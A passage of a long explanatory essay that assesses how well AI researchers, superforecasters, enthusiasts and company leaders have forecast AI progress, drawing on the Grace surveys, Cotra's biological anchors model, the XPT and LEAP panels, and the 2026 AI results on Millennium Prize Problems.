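| Explain a program's moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not yet |

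Alexander graded the forecasts about a year after the survey, and the earliest date in them was 2024, so no milestone had yet had time to be late. The absence of late milestones is therefore not evidence about the forecasts' accuracy. The number of early ones is much stronger evidence against the forecasts. Eight of the nine milestones arrived before the date by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance. (Alexander calls the range from the 10% date to the 90% date a 90% interval, though it covers 80%.) If all 32 forecasts were well calibrated, only about three milestones should ever arrive that early, and eight already had. His count may also be too low, since he marks transcribing speech and making a video from a new angle as unmet here, though he had marked both as met when he graded the 2016 survey.

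AI had already reached some of the milestones before the survey began. The program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the researchers predicted this for 2027. By 2021 AI had learned to group unfamiliar images and write simple Python, and they predicted both for 2025. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. But Alexander points to five other milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. Nobody had publicly reached these before the survey, so that assumption doesn't explain the errors. Feasible meant achievable in under a year, so all five were already feasible, but the researchers' answers ranged from four years to ten.

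A single product caused all five of these failures, so they are closer to one mistake than to five. Researchers also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would manage the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between how soon they expected AI to manage each task and what happened at 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The task they expected soonest was again Angry Birds.

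### How "about six years" can look prescient

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone who wants to convey that a problem is hard but solvable might say six years, whatever the current year is. Suppose that AI reaches a milestone in 2023. A researcher with this habit asked in 2010 would have said 2016, which is seven years too early. With equally little knowledge, the same researcher would have said 2022 if asked in 2016 and looked prescient, or 2028 if asked in 2022 and looked foolish within months.

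The writer Charles Platt observed that long-range forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about thirty years away. That is soon enough to interest an audience but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to it.

The 2016 and 2022 surveys give a rough measure of researchers' tendency to place milestones a fixed number of years away. Forecasts made entirely this way would have slipped by six years between the surveys, while forecasts tied to fixed dates would not have moved. The median slip over the 32 milestones was three years, halfway between the two. In both surveys, researchers placed tasks that sounded easy about three years away and tasks that sounded moderately hard five to ten years away.

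Some slippage in forecasts is reasonable, because a forecaster who learns that something has still not happened should usually expect it later than before. If breakthroughs come at random, like rolling a 1 on a 20-sided die, the expected wait never shortens. But this justifies a later date only when the forecaster has learned nothing else. By 2022 there was plenty of public evidence that language models were improving quickly at writing, programming and answering questions, and researchers still moved their forecasts for most milestones in those areas later.

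The slide also has three exceptions. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates moved 29 years earlier for proving publishable theorems, 24 years earlier for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, and 14 years earlier for writing a bestselling novel. A habit of always naming the same number of years ahead can't produce changes like these. Zhang and colleagues had found much the same pattern in 2019, before GPT-3, when 296 researchers gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones. They forecast the bestseller for 2034, while the 2016 respondents had forecast it for 2059. The dates moved earlier even though the 2019 question was stricter, asking when a laboratory would publicly achieve the task instead of when it could. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language processing was the reason.

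The AI proofs of 2026 suggest that researchers were right to move their forecasts for mathematics earlier, but should have moved them much further. Even in 2023, respondents to Grace's survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it proved publishable theorems or solved a famous unsolved problem.

### Two dates for the same event

A forecaster with a model should give consistent answers to questions that mean the same thing. Grace's team tested this by asking about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it called full automation of labour. Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can presumably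 do every job, so the estimated date for full automation of labour should be no later than the one for high-level machine intelligence.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap persisted in 2023, when the two questions drew more than 2,400 usable answers, so a small sample doesn't explain it. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had tried to name one of the last jobs to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem more distant. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that difference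 is unlikely to explain a gap of seventy years.

A smaller change of wording also has a large effect. In 2023, respondents asked to name years for given probabilities put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. Alexander compares these results with a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". He thinks people with settled opinions ignore such differences, while people who form an opinion on the spot are influenced by the wording.

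The 2016 answers contain another contradiction. Researchers who had studied in North America as undergraduates expected machines to outperform people at every task in 74 years, but expected the automation of their own job, AI research, to take about 124. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do so at every task in 30 years. Citations and seniority made no clear difference to the forecasts. Both groups work in the same field and have access to the same papers, so something other than the technical evidence must be influencing many of their answers.

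Zhang and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation between people's forecasts for the milestones and their forecasts for human-level AI. Someone who thinks AI progress is fast should tend to expect both sooner. The forecasts for individual milestones were noisy, which makes a real connection harder to detect, but a widely shared model of progress should still have produced some detectable correlation.

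Many respondents had probably never needed a forecasting model. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The team also discarded answers from 206 people who said an event was less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

Researchers' forecasts for tasks may loosely reflect their experience of progress in their own areas. In 2023 the team asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human ability the area had covered in that time. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 years to human level. This is close to the 24 years respondents forecast for every task, and far from the 93 they forecast for every occupation.

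The surveys support Branwen's charge that the profession has no coherent model, but they can't show that no researcher has one, because an average hides any minority whose answers are consistent. Experts who forecast more regularly are also very divided, which they would not be if they shared a model of progress. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts on one panel in 2025 gave AI about an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only about 30%.

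### Changes of mind between surveys

Branwen's charge about learning is harder to test. The best-known change in the surveys came between 2022 and 2023, when the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Of the 32 milestones, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average change of one year. If respondents had simply given the same number of years until each event as in 2022, all of these dates would have moved more than a year later.

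The profession's view changed between the two surveys, at least among the researchers who respond to them. Different people answered each survey, so the change doesn't show how far any individual moved. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, but that doesn't explain the change, because people who had published at the original two conferences gave almost the same date for high-level machine intelligence as everyone else. Chance is an unlikely explanation too, since a test on the people who named years put the odds of so large a difference arising by chance at about one in ten thousand.

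The timing of the change reflects less well on researchers, because the date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that includes GPT-3. It then moved by 13 years in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT, which used the same general approach. Branwen could say that researchers ignored the scientific evidence and responded when the public did. But ChatGPT and its successors may have given them new evidence by doing reliably what GPT-3 had done only sometimes. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right. Either way, researchers did change their forecasts, and in 2023 they moved towards shorter timelines, as people who had learned from the surprise should have done.

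Following the same people over time is a better test of learning. Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 people's 2019 answers to their earlier ones. In a little over three years, the group's forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. This is the opposite of what Branwen would call learning, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

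A larger test comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). LEAP's experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, a different population from the authors Grace surveys. In the summer of 2025 the panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 includes agriculture, and level 10 includes the rise of humans. Each panellist assigned a probability to each level, and these probabilities give that person's expected level.

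The panel answered the question again in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times mostly raised their forecasts, but only slightly.

| Group | Expected level in 2025 | Expected level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
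| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one level. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

A small change could mean that people ignored the evidence or that they had already expected it, since someone who forecasts rapid progress has no reason to revise the forecast when it arrives. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which closed roughly half of the gap between the groups. They may learn faster, or they may have had more to learn because they started lower. The question is also about AI's importance to society, so an expert could be impressed by a new model and still doubt that companies will adopt it quickly.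 LEAP shows that these experts do change their views, but no one can tell whether they moved far enough until the outcome can be judged in 2040.

### An explicit model with one bad input

If researchers forecast poorly because they lack a model, forecasts from an explicit model should be better. The best-known example is the "biological anchors" report, which the forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. *Biological Anchors*, a summary of the report, describes transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, and from that how much compute it would take to train a network of similar power. Because nobody knew the right comparison, she took a weighted average of several, including one based on all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution.

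She then estimated how fast the available effective compute would grow. Effective compute is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. If companies do three times as much computation and their algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold. Transformative AI becomes likely at about the time effective compute reaches the estimated requirement. Her median date was 2053.

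*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, considers most of this a success. It credits Cotra with foreseeing that progress would come from larger training runs and with predicting the growth of spending and the fall in the price of compute fairly well. Her serious mistake was to expect the efficiency of algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when it has improved by about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, she forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

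To see how much the difference matters, suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, roughly the increase the review describes. The number of years from 2020 is then 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The growth Cotra expected | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| The same, with algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
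| All inputs corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's full model spreads its probability over several targets, so its dates differ from these, but correcting it has a similar effect. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, in which AI speeds up AI research, had a median of 2043. In 2025 John Crox put recent data from Epoch AI into Davidson's model, and it gave 2030.

Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 70% a year, which she lowered because progress on a broader goal might be slower. Later research found instead that efficiency improves faster at the frontier than on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious gains. The 70% rate was much too low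 even before she lowered it.

One critic suspects that social pressure determined Cotra's date in advance, and that she would have adjusted another input to keep it respectable if her rate of algorithmic progress had been higher. As evidence, the critic notes that when she moved her own estimate to 2040 in 2022, none of the several reasons she gave was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. In her defence, her source was almost the only study available, so she had little choice. Nobody can rule out the suspicion, but a critic could raise it about any forecast that turned out wrong.

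A more useful criticism is that the model was overconfident. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that it used single fixed values instead of ranges for important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour. A range for algorithmic progress that included a threefold yearly improvement would have given early dates a much higher probability, even with the same central estimate.

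### Whether a model is what matters

Cotra's careful model put the median in 2053. Researchers surveyed in 2016, 2019 and 2022, most of whom seem to have had no such model, put human-level AI in 2060 or 2061. If the review is right that the 2050s are now implausible, her model barely improved the forecast date.

The model did help people find the mistake. Once Epoch AI had measured algorithmic progress, others could see which input was wrong, replace it and calculate a new date. Nobody can correct a survey answer of "about six years" this way, because it doesn't include any inputs to check. Learning from a failed prediction is much easier when the forecaster has written down the reasons for it, and the surveys collect almost none. Branwen's two charges are therefore connected, because researchers without a model will find it hard to learn from their errors even if they want to.

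The corrected date of 2030 has not yet proved accurate either. The review praises it for matching the current mood, but that doesn't show it is right, and many experts don't share the mood. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, close to Cotra's original date of 2053. The definitions differ, since LEAP's AGI has to outperform strong professionals at almost all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Still, 2053 isn't refuted just because people who follow AI closely now favor an earlier date.

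Forecasts can also be informative when the forecaster has no explicit model. In 2016 the researchers estimated fairly well how many of 32 tasks AI would master within a few years, though few of them could have explained how they did it. Anyone who relied on that total would have correctly expected a good deal of progress. But the order in which they expected AI to master the tasks was unreliable, as were the dates in the 2022 survey.

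## Who has forecast AI progress accurately

Even if AI researchers forecast AI badly, they could still forecast it better than anyone else. Testing this means having different groups forecast the same events and comparing their forecasts with the outcomes. In an early comparison in 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected decades of published predictions about human-level AI and concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Katja Grace later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was wrong. Even a correct comparison couldn't have shown whose dates were more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived.

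More recent comparisons use questions that can be settled within a few years, such as how well the best AI system will score on a particular test.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics or related subjects. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagree about such dangers can persuade one another, and whether people who forecast the next few years well hold different views about the next century than less accurate forecasters do.

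Participants first made their forecasts alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. After a round of discussion, they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, whose members argued again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, compared with about 15 minutes for Grace's survey. As *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, the organisers rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

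The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
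|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, achieved in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who failed to expect it would have missed all of them. They are therefore closer to a single result, which was two to four times as probable according to the experts as according to the superforecasters. If the four had been independent, that ratio would have been about 65, which would be very strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

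The experts may also have benefited from being optimistic about technology in general. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. People who expect their own field to advance quickly will seem insightful if it does, even if they don't understand why it advanced.

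Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Participants' accuracy on these questions had no clear connection with how high they thought existential risk was.

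Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, were much harder to beat. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either. The institute attributes this partly to the fact that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the extended trend.

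In earlier contests, professional forecasters were more accurate than AI experts. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they underestimated progress, that forecasters did so again in a follow-up contest about 2023, and that AI experts underestimated it by even more. So neither group is reliably more accurate than the other on AI, though both underestimated progress in the contests and the XPT.

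The next large batch of XPT questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so the outcome will be another test of which group was too cautious.

### Enthusiasts forecast 2025

Some forecasters have come much closer. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest invited people to forecast the year's AI progress, and 421 did. Most followed AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and another forecasting group to analyse the answers.

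| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking-competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

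The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, and the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. The OSWorld forecast was also clearly too low. Epoch AI initially called it fairly close, based on a reported result of 66.3%, but later corrected that result to 72.6%.

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average. The no-change rule, which did well in the XPT, would have missed by about 30, but it is a weak baseline for a quantity that everyone knows is changing fast.

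A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and their explanations suggest why the Cybench forecasts were wrong. Some focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that hacks well attracts scrutiny. Some respondents were also careless and forecast impossibly high average scores on RE-Bench. That benchmark gives a model 0 for the code it starts with and 1 for matching a human expert's solution, and the highest possible average is about 1.82.

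The same forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for their ability to act autonomously, and 30% that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier score for these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time. They had doubted that a model could give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that standard.

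They also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, expecting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern about technology, which they evidently found harder to predict than test scores. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

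Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. We therefore can't use the 2025 results to decide whose longer-term dates to prefer. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because the tests may leave out much of what people do at work.

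### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

LEAP, a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, offers a broader comparison. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they chose the survey's 339 experts as people a government would be likely to consult. The experts answer a new survey every month and spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three. For a typical numerical question, each person gives a median and a range that should contain the answer half the time.

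In those early surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. If building AI systems gave people private knowledge of how fast the systems would improve, the forecasts of computer scientists and industry staff should have differed from the others'. Perhaps that knowledge spreads quickly to anyone who follows the subject, or doesn't help much with questions like these.

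In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is on the LEAP panel, scored about 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He compared his own forecasts with the panel's, with statements by company leaders and with what happened. His forecasts were the figures in an article he had published in March 2025 and the formal forecasts he had made for LEAP since August 2025. The table combines some of his results with the institute's reports on the panel.

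| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task completed 80% of the time | 3.4 hours (experts) and 3.5 hours (superforecasters) by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
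| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic. He thinks someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

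His own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, but the best system reached 40% by the end of 2025, exactly as the AI Digest respondents had forecast months earlier. On three of his five formal forecasts the outcome fell within his range, and the other two forecasts were much too low. That is a respectable result if his ranges were the kind LEAP collects, since about half the outcomes should fall outside them. Two misses in the same direction could be chance.

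The panel's errors are harder to attribute to chance, because so many large groups missed in the same direction. But as in the XPT, most of the errors stem from one surge in language models. Some of the measurements are also rough. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* pointed out that the programming score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five, while the four best earlier models had solved three between them. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems.

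Benchmarks also tend to make forecasters look too cautious when progress is fast. People write new tests that current systems mostly fail, so scores start near zero. A forecaster who predicts a score of 14% can be at most 14 points too high but as much as 86 points too low.

Superforecasters were slow in 2025, but they have apparently caught up and may not stay at the bottom of the ranking. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert said 2030, and the public said 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

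Company leaders are the hardest group to rank because they rarely give a probability or precise terms, so their record depends heavily on which statements someone counts. A written scenario is easier to check. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, two of its creators estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had described, so a change they expected to take a year would take about 18 months. By July they had raised the estimate to 75%, and Todd puts it between 70% and 90%. Most forecasters had thought the scenario far too fast, but it turned out closer to the actual pace than their own forecasts. It also underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, projecting $38 billion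 a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Most groups did not expect AI to have large effects on total employment or economic output by now, nor did Todd, and it hasn't had them. So the general underestimate concerns what AI systems can do and what customers pay for them, and may not extend to AI's effects on everyone else.

### Choosing which trend to extend

The XPT suggests that a simple trend line can compete with human forecasters, but someone has to choose the line. Todd's account of his mistakes shows how much that choice matters. At the start of 2025, he couldn't tell whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate it had reached since 2024 or return to the older, slower one. He often forecast something halfway between the two, but the faster rate continued.

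He had also been thinking in percentage points when he should have been thinking in multiples. He now believes that on a new benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one year, a forecaster who adds two points every year expects 12% after four more years, while one who doubles the score every year expects 64%.

A benchmark score can't keep doubling past 100%, so the second forecaster also has to guess where growth will slow. Some AI Digest respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep rising steeply until the benchmark was nearly solved, but scores stalled at about 81%, and Epoch AI could find no clear reason why.

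A trend can also speed up. Many respondents forecast the AI companies' revenue by assuming that it would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. Their starting figure was out of date, though even tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion.

Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. He had recorded his numbers, so he could trace the mistakes, as others had traced the error in Cotra's model.

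### Why famous predictions were too high

A different way of collecting forecasts gives the opposite result. Every year jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong, gathers notable predictions about AI and grades earlier ones that have come due. Of 11 predictions about 2025, eight expected too much progress, one was partly right, one was correct, and one, jessicata's own, expected too little.

Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. That spring, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and jessicata judged this false six months later. Someone on X expected a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge, but the best model she found scored 37%. Another predicted that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of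 improvement. Of these forecasters, only the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, was correct. He predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

Both results can be true if the forecasts were selected differently. Suppose that 1,000 people forecast a benchmark score, that their forecasts average 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the result is 50%. About three quarters of them were too low. But perhaps only the people who expect more than 70% announce their forecasts, because lower forecasts seem less interesting. About 23 people would do so, and all of them would be too high. Someone who collected only the announced forecasts would conclude that people overestimate AI, even though most of the 1,000 underestimated it. As jessicata says herself, people who make notable short-term predictions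 are more likely to think AI will soon be impressive.

LEAP chooses its panel before asking the questions, so it avoids this problem and is a better guide than the announcements to what informed people believed, though the announcements better reflect what the public hears. People who felt in 2025 that AI was overhyped could therefore have been right about the predictions they came across but wrong about what most experts thought.

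The two sets of forecasts also differ in subject. Several of the failed predictions were about AGI or the replacement of workers, which depend on much more than test scores. Some bold predictions were wrong only about the date. For example, one person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and was off by less than a year.

### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2040

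The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven problems, and until 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The median forecasts for the end of 2030 were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. For the end of 2040, the median expert gave 60%.

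AI produced results on three of the problems in the autumn of 2026. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* gives their status on 23 November:

| Problem | Result | Clay Institute's listing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow | OpenAI announced on 8 September that solutions can break down | Active |
| Riemann hypothesis, about the zeros of a function connected with prime numbers | Alpöge released a computer-checked proof, developed with Claude, on 20 November | Active |
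| Yang–Mills theory and the mass gap | OpenAI announced a proof of the existence half on 26 October | Unsolved |

Either of the other two results could settle the LEAP question alone, but the Yang–Mills result can't, because half of that problem remains open. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution adds a smooth outside force on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* provide for a result in either direction.

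But LEAP's terms require more than a correct proof. Murphy and colleagues specify that the Clay Institute must credibly report either that AI found a solution or that the people who found it testify to substantial help from AI. The help counts as substantial if most of a five-specialist panel agree that AI's part was original and important, and that nobody would likely have produced it without AI. If the Clay Institute makes no credible report by the deadline, the answer is no.

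The requirement of substantial help should be easy to meet. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that OpenAI's mathematicians directed about 10,000 AI agents. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and models working together. The mathematicians' involvement would matter more for Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site that counts only an AI "operating independently" and requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026, a few months before the announcement, the median date from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

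The timing is less certain. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Institute said only that the Navier–Stokes problem was "apparently" settled. Its rules let it consider a solution for the prize only after a journal or other approved outlet has published it, two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Even if an approved outlet had published the Navier–Stokes paper on the day of the announcement, the institute couldn't consider it before September 2028. It awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture about seven years after Grigori Perelman posted his proof.

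Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had read these rules before he answered. He gave only 2% for the end of 2027 because someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He suspects the rules also explain other panelists' low forecasts for 2030. LEAP doesn't strictly require the prize, so an early statement by the Clay Institute might be enough, but a cautious forecaster would not have counted on one.

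Under these rules, a bad forecast of when AI will be able to do the mathematics can score well. If the Clay Institute confirms a solution in December 2030, the median expert's 20.4% for that year has a squared error of 0.63. If it confirms the same solution in January 2031, the forecast gets 0.04, although AI's abilities are no different. Todd's 7% chance for the end of 2027 will probably score very well too, but a fair judge should agree with him that it was "woefully off", because he misjudged how soon AI would be able to do the mathematics.

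The detailed wording of the questions can't explain every error. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054, almost 30 years too late. Metaculus forecasters did better on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a question from another user, isinlor (2020), that asked only who would solve it. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance.

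One of the closest forecasts included no probability. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, and later press reports suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced its result about 20 months after his remark. If Hassabis was thinking only of his own company, he was wrong about who would do it, but he was very close on the problem and the date. Mayland says he considered whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating, and that the remark then influenced his own forecast more than anything else. Mayland's 40% for 2030 was about twice the panel's median. This is only one example, and many confident predictions by company leaders have been wrong, but anyone who dismissed everything insiders said in public would have missed one of the best clues available.

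### A vote share mistaken for a probability

For LEAP's most quoted result, Murphy and colleagues described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. They asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the best match for the progress made by then. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, in which AI compresses years of research into months or less and writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, but it is a forecast of the panelists' choices, not a probability of the scenario.

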